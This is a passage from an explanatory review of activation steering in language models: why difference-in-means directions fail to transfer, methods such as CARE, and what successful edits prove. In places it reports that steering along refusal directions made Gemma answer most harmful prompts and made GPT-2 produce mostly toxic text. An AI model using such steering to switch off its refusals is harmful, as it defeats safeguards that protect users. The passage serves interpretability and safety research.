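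The fourfold average advantage in preference overstates how much better the gradient-based direction performed. The contrastive direction lowered preference more in 6 of the 11 categories, but large increases in two others, socioeconomic status and race combined with socioeconomic status, nearly cancelled its average improvement. The gradient-based direction had small effects in most categories.

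Li and colleagues then tested whether the constraint on "unknown" caused the benefit. On the age questions, they applied it to one of the other two options or left it out. At the main layer, every version reduced the share of "unknown" answers by 0.9 points and improved preference by 0.025 to 0.031. The benefit therefore seems to come from using gradients, not from the constraint. This fits the AxBench results, in which a vector trained through the later layers also steered better than the difference in means.

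The method did not help every model. On Llama-3.2-3B, the gradient-based direction raised preference by 0.012, while the contrastive direction lowered it by 0.050 and had little effect on the answer rate.

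## Why does a direction that works on one set of prompts fail on another?

A direction can fail on new prompts for three reasons. The original sets may have contained a confound that the new prompts don't share. The model may encode the concept differently in different contexts, such as direct questions and role-play. Or the original two sets may never have been well separated, in which case the direction was always unreliable.

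A simple equation shows how these problems differ. Let $y$ be $+1$ for texts with the concept and $-1$ for texts without it, let $z$ be $+1$ in one context and $-1$ in another, and suppose the activation is

$$a = b + yC + zE + yzS + v$$

Here $C$ is the part of the concept's encoding that is the same in both contexts, $E$ is the effect of the context itself, $S$ is the difference in how the model encodes the concept in the two contexts, and $v$ is whatever is peculiar to the text. If $z$ averages $r$ in the positive set and $-r$ in the negative set, the difference in means is

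$$\Delta = 2C + 2rE$$

The context is a confound whenever $r$ isn't zero. Balancing the contexts removes $E$ but not $S$. The two sets differ by $2C + 2S$ in one context and by $2C - 2S$ in the other, so if $S$ is large, no single vector fits both differences. Poor separation means $C$ is small compared with the variation in $v$.

Single words can also introduce confounds. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) argue in *Steering by Influence* that a few tokens can dominate a plain average, and they give more weight to texts that express the concept strongly.

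### Variation between inputs

In 2024, Tan and colleagues showed that a vector with a positive average effect can still push many inputs the wrong way. They studied 40 multiple-choice datasets on a Llama 2 and a Qwen 1.5 model, both now several generations old. For each question, they added the vector at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the difference between the two answers' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes, which means that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on them.

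The answer letter explained part of this variation. Although each letter was the intended answer equally often, steering worked better in a dataset about corrigibility when the intended answer was B, and in one about the model's knowledge of itself when it was A. If we treat the letter as the context, balancing had made $r$ zero, but the model could still respond differently to the two letters. In many datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

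Tan and colleagues also added instructions, in the system prompt or the user's message, that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets where steering worked well without these instructions usually worked well with them, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Steering had smaller effects on average when the instructions were added, especially in Qwen. Datasets where steering worked well in one model also tended to work well in the other (0.77), so success seems to depend more on the behaviour and its dataset than on the model.

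Vectors transferred somewhat better between two kinds of prompt when the unsteered model already behaved similarly on both. This is a problem for steering, because its usual purpose is to produce behaviour the model doesn't normally show.

### Two predictors of reliable steering

Braun and colleagues looked for properties of the activations that predict which behaviours can be steered well. Braun extended the work in a June 2025 thesis, which appeared online in February 2026. Both studies used 36 multiple-choice datasets and the same Llama 2 model, with 250 pairs to compute each vector and 500 questions to test it.

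One predictor is the discriminability index $d'$, which Hundia and colleagues used to rank layers. It is the gap between the two sets' mean projections onto the difference-in-means direction, relative to the spread of the projections. If both sets of projections are normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold halfway between their means classifies 69% of texts correctly when $d' = 1$, 84% when $d' = 2$ and 98% when $d' = 4$.

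The other predictor is the agreement among the pair differences $d_i$, measured by their average cosine similarity with the vector they produce:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d_i \cdot \Delta}{\|d_i\|\,\|\Delta\|}$$

Suppose one dataset has the pair differences $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and another has $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$. Both average to $(1, 0)$, but the agreement is 0.71 for the first and 0.32 for the second. Agreement is never zero in practice, because each difference is part of the average. With 250 unrelated differences of equal length, it would be about $1/\sqrt{250}$, or 0.06.

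Both measures correlated significantly with the average effect of steering and with the share of inputs that it moved the wrong way. The two sets barely overlapped along the difference in means in the datasets where steering worked best, but overlapped heavily where it worked worst.

Steering moved about a third of all inputs the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. In the six datasets where steering worked best, the share was between 9.5% and 22.5%, depending on the format of the prompts used to build the vector. In the six where it worked worst, the share was about half, no better than chance. If the effects on individual inputs are normally distributed and a third of them are negative, their standard deviation is more than twice the average effect.

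High agreement doesn't guarantee good steering, however. In some of Braun's formats, an instruction to show the behaviour came before every positive question, and an instruction to avoid it came before every negative one. The pair differences then agreed much more closely. With some of these formats, ten pairs gave nearly the same vector as the full set, with a cosine above 0.95 for most datasets. But these vectors steered no better than those from the other formats. Some of the agreement probably came from the wording of the two instructions, because any difference that is present in every pair raises agreement, even if it isn't part of the concept.

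Which inputs moved the wrong way also depended on the format. Vectors from different formats had cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.86. They mostly succeeded on the same datasets, but their effects on individual questions were often only weakly correlated, and sometimes negatively correlated.

Braun also measured separation along a probe's direction and the Fisher direction. Even the datasets that steered worst showed almost no overlap along these directions. This is weak evidence about how the model represents the behaviours, because Braun trained both classifiers on the same 1,000 activations used for the measurement. A linear classifier can separate that few activations however they are labelled.

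### When the context predicts the label

Karlekar and colleagues tested what happens when the label can almost be determined from the context, which they call the environment, during training. For refusal, the environment was the style of the prompt, either a direct request or one disguised by role-play, a hypothetical or obscure wording. For toxicity, it was the demographic group a statement was about. A third task was to identify whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, in simple phrases and in longer ones such as "The grandfather that the father visits".

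In the refusal training data, 95% of the harmful prompts were disguised and 95% of the harmless ones were direct, so the correlation between disguise and harmfulness was $r = 0.9$. The researchers tested each direction on prompts with the same correlation, with no correlation and with the correlation reversed. A direction that detected only the style would be 95% accurate on the first set, 50% on the second and 5% on the third.

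Their method, Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE), learns a shared direction $w_0$ and a residual direction $w_z$ for each environment. Each residual is perpendicular to the shared direction, so it can't duplicate it, and all the directions have length 1. For a text in environment $z$, the score is

$$c = w_0 \cdot a + w_z \cdot a + \text{bias}$$

CARE trains all the directions together to predict the labels, as a logistic probe would. An optional second loss trains each residual to predict the label by itself. Another optional term penalises the shared direction for doing worse in some environments than in others. After training, one can use the shared direction alone, or with an environment's residual if the environment is known.

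To test steering, Karlekar and colleagues replaced each activation's component along the direction with a fixed push towards the opposite behaviour. They compared the probabilities of two openings, "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill your request" and "Certainly! Here". The steering ratio is the probability of the opening that suited the prompt divided by the probability of the other, averaged per token. A ratio below 1 means steering reversed the model's preference, and smaller ratios mean stronger steering. The table shows accuracy and the steering ratio for Gemma-2B.

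| Direction | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 94.7%, 0.007 | 69.3%, 0.012 | 44.0%, 0.044 |
| Logistic probe | 94.5%, 0.25 | 70.8%, 0.33 | 46.5%, 0.81 |
| CARE, shared direction | 91.0%, 0.011 | 86.8%, 0.008 | 81.5%, 0.010 |
| CARE, shared plus residual | 96.7%, 0.013 | 70.4%, 0.007 | 43.4%, 0.006 |

The accuracies imply that the difference in means correctly classified about 98% of prompts with the usual combination of style and label, but only about 41% of the others. The implied accuracy of CARE's shared direction was slightly lower on the usual combinations, at about 92%, but much higher on the others, at about 81%.

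Adding the residual removed this advantage. In training, 95% of the disguised prompts were harmful, so the residual for that environment could lower the loss just by giving every disguised prompt a high score. Three established methods for learning one direction that works across environments reached 47.0 to 47.5% accuracy after the reversal, no better than the ordinary probe.

### Reading a concept and changing it

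The difference-in-means direction still steered Gemma strongly after the reversal, although the direction's accuracy had fallen below chance. A ratio of 0.044 means the opposite opening was about 23 times as likely per token.

The equation shows how this can happen. Suppose $C$ and $E$ are perpendicular and both have length 1, and $S$ is zero. The difference in means then points along $C + 0.9E$. Its dot product with the signal in a harmful, disguised prompt is $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$, but for a harmful, direct prompt it is only $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$. Ordinary variation between texts would easily hide a signal that small. A step along this direction still moves 74% as far along $C$ as an equally long step along $C$ itself. The steering test also used the true label to decide which way to push, so it didn't depend on classifying the prompt correctly.

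Toxicity in GPT-2 gave a more extreme example. In training, 65% of the statements were about LGBTQ people, and 5% were about each of the other seven groups. On test sets that focused on one of those other groups, the difference in means from layer 11 was only 52.7% accurate on average. But steering with this direction raised the share of toxic continuations from 17.5% to 94.6%, while steering with CARE's shared direction and residual together raised it to 52.2%. The judge scored toxicity and not fluency, so some of this text may have been incoherent.

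The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues selected by its effect on behaviour classified prompts with about 50% accuracy on all three refusal test sets. It still made Gemma answer 75 to 100% of harmful prompts and refuse 77 to 100% of harmless ones, depending on prompt style and test set. Giving every prompt the same label would also score 50%, so the low accuracy may come from a badly placed threshold as well as from the direction.

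Steering sometimes failed after the reversal. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the ratio for the difference in means rose from 0.78 to 3.45 at layer 10 and from 0.43 to 2.20 at layer 15, so the edit no longer flipped the model's preference. After the reversal, CARE's shared direction was 44.5% accurate at layer 10 and 51.5% accurate at layer 15, which was about twice as accurate as the difference in means but no better than guessing.

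### How far CARE's shared direction transfers

Karlekar and colleagues also tested their toxicity directions on statements about five groups absent from training: Jewish people, Latinos, Muslims, Native Americans and people with mental disabilities. They tested each group with three combinations of model and layer. CARE's shared direction was the most accurate in 11 of the 15 comparisons and had the highest average accuracy in every combination.

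The refusal test used 400 prompts, half harmful and half disguised, from WildGuard, a dataset not used in training. In Gemma, the shared direction was 79.7% accurate, compared with 66.5% for the best method other than CARE. In Qwen, its lead was only 3 to 3.5 percentage points.

It is less clear why the shared direction transfers better. In the singular-and-plural task, the researchers retrained CARE after swapping a random share of the environment labels. With half of them swapped, the labels carry no information about the environment. After the reversal, the shared direction trained on those labels was still 75.0% accurate in a Ministral model, compared with 77.6% with correct labels. In GPT-2, it was 88.0% accurate, compared with 83.5% with correct labels. Ordinary probes scored about 7% in the Ministral model and 19% in GPT-2.

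Karlekar and colleagues see this as evidence that the shared direction is stable. But if random labels work about as well as correct ones, the improvement in this task can't depend much on knowing the environments. It may come from another part of the training, such as using two perpendicular directions of fixed length. The researchers didn't repeat the test for refusal or toxicity.

### Several effects in one vector

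A vector can also transfer poorly because it averages several effects whose proportions differ between datasets. Suppose a concept has two perpendicular components of equal length. If 80% of the pairs in one dataset show the first component and 20% show the second, the average is $(0.8, 0.2)$. In a dataset with the opposite proportions, it is $(0.2, 0.8)$. The cosine similarity between the two vectors is only 0.47, even though neither dataset contains a confound.

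In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) split averages of this kind into parts. For a medical vector, they recorded activations from answers to biomedical questions and to general instructions. They paired each medical activation with the most similar general one and took the difference. They then trained a small sparse autoencoder to rebuild each difference from about 4 of 16 learned directions. Finally, they steered with each direction, used a language model to describe the effect, and kept the directions that were relevant and distinct.

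At layer 20 of a Qwen model, four directions remained. One produced text about cell signalling and gene regulation, another about treatments and procedures, a third about research studies, and the fourth about diseases and their complications. The original average produced text on much more varied topics, from immune signalling to the fuel consumption of heavy traffic.

To measure consistency, the researchers steered the model on 128 instructions and had a language model name the main concept that steering had added to each reply. They compared the meanings of these names. At this layer, the average similarity was 0.21 for the original vector and 0.33 for the four separate directions. The separate directions were also more consistent on average in six of the other seven combinations of dataset, model and layer. In the exception, the original vector for unsafe replies was already quite specific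 because it mostly represented cyberattacks.

Part of this gain came from selecting the directions. When Hiramatsu and colleagues applied the same filter to randomly chosen pair differences, those also became more consistent, though usually less so than the learned directions. The vectors for unsafe replies also contained components linked to refusal, so a vector's overall effect can be the net result of components that push in opposite directions.

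### Telling the causes apart

A researcher can usually narrow down the cause with a few extra measurements on test prompts that combine the concept with each context, including combinations that were rare in the original sets.

| Check | Confound | Different encoding | Poor separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d'$ on new pairs from the original source | High | High if one context dominates the source | Low |
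| Accuracy for each combination of concept and context | Low where the original correlation no longer holds | Low in contexts that were rare in the original sets | Low for most combinations |
| New direction from balanced sets | Works in both contexts | Still works poorly in at least one context | Still works poorly |
| Separate directions for each context | Similar, and each works in both contexts | Different, and each works best in its own context | Unstable, and neither works well |

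Computing a separate direction within each context is especially useful because $E$ is then the same in both sets and cancels, leaving $2C + 2S$ in one context and $2C - 2S$ in the other. If these are nearly parallel, their average is a good replacement for the original direction. Karlekar and colleagues didn't include this average in their comparison. It would have been noisy on their data, since only about 25 of the 500 refusal training prompts had the unusual combination of style and label.

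Sampling noise also lowers the cosine similarity between the two directions, so a low value alone doesn't show that the model encodes the concept differently in the two contexts. To estimate the effect of noise, the researcher can split the pairs from one context into random halves and compare the directions computed from each. If those directions have a cosine of 0.80, and directions from equally large samples of the two contexts have a cosine of 0.75, there is little evidence that the encoding differs. If the directions from the two halves have a cosine of only 0.2, the researcher needs more pairs or a clearer contrast before comparing contexts.

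Another check with CARE is to give each text the residual from the wrong environment and measure how much accuracy falls. Karlekar and colleagues tried this on partly artificial activations whose structure they knew. Accuracy barely changed when the concept had the same direction in both environments, but fell sharply when the directions conflicted. An ordinary probe was 99.7% accurate in the first case, even with the training correlation reversed, but only 54.1% accurate in the second.

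The researcher should also steer in each context and record the share of inputs where the behaviour shifts the wrong way, because classification accuracy alone is not enough to decide whether to keep a direction. Gemma's results show that a direction can classify prompts badly and still steer well. A direction can also separate two sets because of their wording and have little effect on the behaviour.

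## What does a successful intervention prove about the model?

Suppose that adding a vector makes a model refuse harmless requests, on new prompts and more strongly than any comparison vector does. This shows that the direction can change the model's behaviour (control). It doesn't show that the model relies on this direction when it refuses without any editing (normal use), or that no other direction would work (uniqueness). People often infer these two claims from control, but each needs its own evidence.

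Evidence for control comes from held-out prompts and control vectors, as in Raj's November 2026 experiments.

Showing that the model normally uses the direction to refuse requests also requires evidence from unedited runs. In those runs, the projection onto the direction should differ between requests the model refuses and requests it answers, even when it answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Raising a harmless request's projection to the level usual for refused requests should cause a refusal, and lowering a refused request's projection to the level usual for harmless requests should prevent one. Moving the projection far beyond either level gives weaker evidence, because the model may never reach that state without intervention.

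To support the claim that a direction is unique, a researcher has to search for other directions and show that they fail, or that they work only because they overlap with the original. When Wollschläger and colleagues searched for other refusal directions, they found cones of them.

Belrose's worst-case theorem helps explain why control proves so little about the other two. Adding the difference in means raises every admissible linear score, so the edit could succeed with many different readouts. Its success therefore doesn't show which one the model has.

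### Truthfulness edits at random attention heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the closely related inference that if editing one part of a model changes a behaviour, that part encodes the behaviour. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, an older model with 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers), using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

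They first repeated an earlier method, Inference-Time Intervention. They ran the model on questions with true and false answers, trained a probe on each head's activations and chose the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. At each of these heads, they added the difference between the mean activations for true and false answers, scaled to the spread of activations along that direction. They used language models to judge the new answers for truthfulness and informativeness. The main score was the product of the two, so a model couldn't do well just by declining to answer.

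They then did the same at 16 random heads, and repeated this for 16 random selections. Editing the heads chosen by probing scored much higher ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), and editing random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness, so the chosen heads seemed special.

Next, they looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads. Let $o$ be the outputs of all the heads in a layer, joined into one vector, and let $W$ be the weights that write these outputs into the residual stream. The edit adds

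$$(p \cdot o)\,Wq$$

to the residual stream. Here $q$ is a steering vector that is zero outside the selected heads, and $p \cdot o$ sets its strength for each token. Wang and Veitch trained $p$ and $q$ to make true answers more probable relative to false ones, up to a limit.

With these optimised edits, the 16 chosen heads did about as well as the same training applied to every head. But the random heads that had failed before often did equally well. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them each matched training on every head on its own, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If the sample is representative, about 200 of the model's heads could do this.

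This can happen because all the heads write to the same residual stream. One head's output has 128 numbers, so an edit there can push the 4,096-dimensional stream in up to 128 independent directions. If those directions are random with respect to some useful direction, their best combination has a cosine of about $\sqrt{128/4096} = 0.18$ with it, and a larger push can make up for the poor alignment. Also, although $q$ was limited to the selected heads, $p$ could read every head in the layer, so an edit at a random head could use information about truthfulness from other heads.

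The chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which are scored by the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers. They may therefore have some special connection to what the model treats as true, but they had no special control over the text it generated.

Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour. By definition, a successful edit shows that editing that location can change the behaviour. It doesn't show that the location is unique or even necessary, which someone would need to know to monitor truthfulness through a few attention heads.

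### Why optimisation makes success less informative

This result is easily applied too broadly to directions computed from means. A successful edit is weaker evidence the more often it would have succeeded anyway. Optimised edits worked at many heads that showed no other sign of encoding truthfulness, so their success is almost no evidence of where truthfulness is encoded. Simple edits usually failed at random heads, so their success at the chosen heads is informative.

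The comparison with random heads is less informative than it looks, though, because the probes and the mean differences came from the same activations. Wang and Veitch point out that at a head with an inaccurate probe, the estimated direction may be mostly noise, and the edit could fail for that reason alone. The comparison may therefore show mainly that the two sets of answers differed measurably at some heads and not at others.

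Choosing a layer and a strength by their effect on behaviour is also optimisation, but a much weaker form of it. Hundia and colleagues' full search covered 110 settings, whereas even a single-head edit has 128 adjustable numbers in $q$, plus those in $p$. Vectors trained through the later layers, like the best ones on AxBench, are closer to Wang and Veitch's optimised edits. They may steer better than the difference in means, but their success is weaker evidence that the model normally uses those directions.

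Researchers had already argued about a related problem, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called an interpretability illusion. Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which is $x$. The first number doesn't affect the output, and the second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but never varies. If the network is run on 1, but the activation's projection on $(0.71, 0.71, 0)$ is replaced with its value for an input of 5, the activation becomes $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output becomes 5, just as if the edit had changed the third number, which normally carries the signal. In GPT-2 Small, they found a direction inside one layer that seemed to work this way, while a direction in the residual stream passed their checks. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in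 *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the proposed test for illusions also rejects good directions, including even the third number in the toy network. They also noted that the suspect direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time.

The difference in means avoids this problem because a dormant coordinate has the same value in both sets, so it cancels when the means are subtracted. In the toy network, the difference between inputs of 5 and inputs of 1 is $(4, 0, 4)$. Adding it to $(1, 0, 1)$ gives $(5, 0, 5)$, which is the activation the network produces for an input of 5. An optimised vector can include dormant coordinates, because training favours any coordinate that changes the output in the desired way, whether or not it normally varies.

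This protection is incomplete because sampling noise from a small prompt set can add dormant components to the mean difference, and a high steering strength can move activations beyond anything the model normally produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention often produce such activations. They are harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but they can also switch on normally inactive pathways. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that the harmless and harmful cases are hard to distinguish in a real network, because nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason.

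### Components that later layers ignore

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that infinitely many vectors have the same effect as any given steering vector, so we can't tell from behaviour alone which one is the "real" one.

Their main proof is short. Let $o(a)$ be the logits that the model computes from an activation $a$, and let $J$ be the matrix of slopes that gives the change in each logit for a small change in each coordinate of $a$. For a small steering strength $\alpha$,

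$$o(a + \alpha v) \approx o(a) + \alpha Jv$$

Suppose there is a vector $n$ that later layers ignore, so that $Jn = 0$. The set of all such vectors is the null space of $J$. Then, for any number $\beta$,

$$J(v + \beta n) = Jv + \beta Jn = Jv$$

so $v + \beta n$ changes the logits exactly as $v$ does. If later layers ignore the third coordinate, for example, $(1, 2, 0)$ and $(1, 2, 5)$ have the same effect.

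The algebra is correct, but it requires a nonzero $n$. A model has many more words in its vocabulary than numbers in an activation, so $J$ has far more rows than columns, and its null space may contain only the zero vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that in practice many directions barely affect the output. Shafran and Geva's measurements support this, but the directions that mattered changed from text to text, and $n$ would have to barely affect the output for every prompt. The equivalence is also only approximate at ordinary steering strengths, where a linear approximation of the model may be poor.

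A second proof relies on changing the model's coordinates and adjusting its weights to match. This changes the numbers in the steering vector but not the model's behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that nobody can do this in a model whose weights are fixed. The proof therefore gives no second steering vector for the model a researcher is studying.

Even where an ignored component exists, the ambiguity is limited. If two vectors have the same effect, so that $Jv = Jv'$, their difference lies in the null space of $J$, and removing the ignored part from each leaves the same vector. The proof therefore shows that one effective direction can have many versions, but it does not show that unrelated directions work equally well.

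Vectors that steer a model identically can still give different readings, so a researcher who wants to monitor a concept can't treat them as interchangeable. For example, if a text has the activation $(0, 0, 3)$, the dot product is 0 with $(1, 2, 0)$ and 15 with $(1, 2, 5)$.

### Do the experiments support the argument?

Venkatesh and Kurapath computed a difference-in-means vector, $v$, for each of three traits (formality, politeness and humour) in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using 50 pairs of prompts per trait. They then added a random perpendicular vector, $v_\perp$, to $v$. They generated ten replies to each of 100 test prompts with $v$ and with $v + v_\perp$, and scored the replies from 0 to 1 using word lists and features such as sentence length.

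The two vectors gave nearly the same scores. The average difference, measured as Cohen's $d$ (the gap between the means divided by their standard deviation), was 0.08 for Qwen and 0.10 for Llama, both below the 0.2 cutoff for equivalence. More surprisingly, steering with $v_\perp$ alone produced 96 to 101% of the score that $v$ did.

That last result should raise doubts about $v$. Random vectors normally have little average effect on a chosen behaviour, as Raj's controls showed. If a random vector changes the behaviour as much as $v$ does, the most likely explanation is that neither has much effect.

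The published tables can't rule this out, because they give no scores without steering. Suppose replies score 0.88 without steering, 0.90 with $v$ and 0.88 with the random vector $v_\perp$. The random vector has no effect, yet its score is 98% of the score for $v$. A fair comparison would subtract the unsteered score from both, giving a gain of 0.02 for $v$ and zero for $v_\perp$. The formality results suggest this is a realistic worry, because the paper equates differences of up to 0.022 with less than 2.5% of the score. That implies scores of about 0.9, which leave little room for steering to raise them.

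The result also depends on the length of the added vector. One description gives $v_\perp$ a length of 1 but doesn't give the length of $v$. If $v$ has length 10, the sum has length $\sqrt{101} \approx 10.05$ and a cosine of 0.995 with $v$, so the sum and $v$ would behave alike in almost any model. According to another description, the researchers scaled the random part to keep the total length about the same. Adding a perpendicular vector always increases the length, so this is possible only if the random part is short relative to $v$ or the sum is rescaled.

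A further test used a perpendicular vector as long as $v$ and measured the logits directly:

$$R = \frac{\|o(v) - o(v + v_\perp)\|}{\|o(v) - o(v_{\text{rand}})\|}$$

Here $o(v)$ stands for the logits after steering with $v$, and $v_{\text{rand}}$ is a random vector of the same length. Venkatesh and Kurapath count values below 1 as support for their argument. The six published values range from 0.49 to 0.90.

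However, $R$ would be below 1 even if the logits responded equally to every direction. Suppose they do, and all three vectors have length $L$. Adding $v_\perp$ moves the activation a distance $L$. Replacing $v$ with a random vector, which will be nearly perpendicular to it, moves the activation $\sqrt{2}L$. $R$ is then $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, and the published values average 0.70. If later layers did not respond to $v_\perp$, $R$ would be close to zero.

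The equivalence also weakened when the researchers extracted and tested vectors in four settings, including medical and legal topics and different genres. Across 24 combinations of model, trait and setting, Cohen's $d$ ranged from 0.21 to 0.63, always above the paper's threshold of 0.2, and seven values were at least 0.5.

These experiments therefore provide little support for the proof. In a better test, the researcher would estimate which directions don't affect later layers and choose a vector in one of them with the same length as $v$. The test would need to show that $v$ clearly changes written replies, that the second vector alone does not, and that their sum changes replies as much as $v$ does.

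There is better evidence against uniqueness. Besides the refusal cones, researchers have used optimisation to find several perpendicular vectors that each steer the same model towards writing code. Each vector may contain part of one useful direction, in which case their average should also steer towards code. Alternatively, later layers could turn perpendicular vectors into nearly parallel activations. Either way, perpendicular steering vectors needn't represent separate concepts.

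### How later layers respond to small changes

In experiments on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, small steps along a difference in means and small steps along random directions affected later layers by very different amounts, which suggests that the choice of direction matters. The researchers computed difference-in-means directions from English to Mandarin, from Python to Haskell and from male to female, using 30 closely matched prompts per class. On ten new prompts, they gradually turned the last token's activation at an early layer towards each direction while keeping its length fixed, then measured how far the activation near the end of the model moved.

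The controls were sparse-autoencoder features and random directions. The random directions were differences between the activations of unrelated web texts. These differences tend to lie along the directions in which activations vary most, so they are a harder control than vectors with random coordinates.

Later activations began to change at much smaller angles along the differences in means than along the random directions. Sparse-autoencoder features mostly behaved like random directions, whether the researchers chose features active on the prompt, features active on the opposite class or random features. The gap also appeared when they added vectors without fixing the length, started from a later layer, or measured changes in next-token probabilities.

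Turning the Qwen model's activation about 20 degrees towards Mandarin also changed its output, with up to about 80% of the tokens becoming Mandarin. The output began to change at roughly the same angle as the later activations did.

One possible explanation is that the model suppresses small random disturbances, which would otherwise interfere with the many concepts it represents, but lets through changes along the directions it uses. If so, the results are evidence that the model normally uses these directions, since the researchers did not choose them for their effect on later layers. Shafran and Geva's comparison with random steps also supports this conclusion.

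But the direction from English to Mandarin points towards activations the model produces for real Mandarin text, while a random direction may not point towards those of any real text. Later layers might be responding to a familiar combination of features rather than to a single direction for language. A direction that contained a confound could pass the test in the same way. The experiments also didn't cover refusal, toxicity or stereotyping, which are harder to isolate with matched prompts than the language of a sentence.
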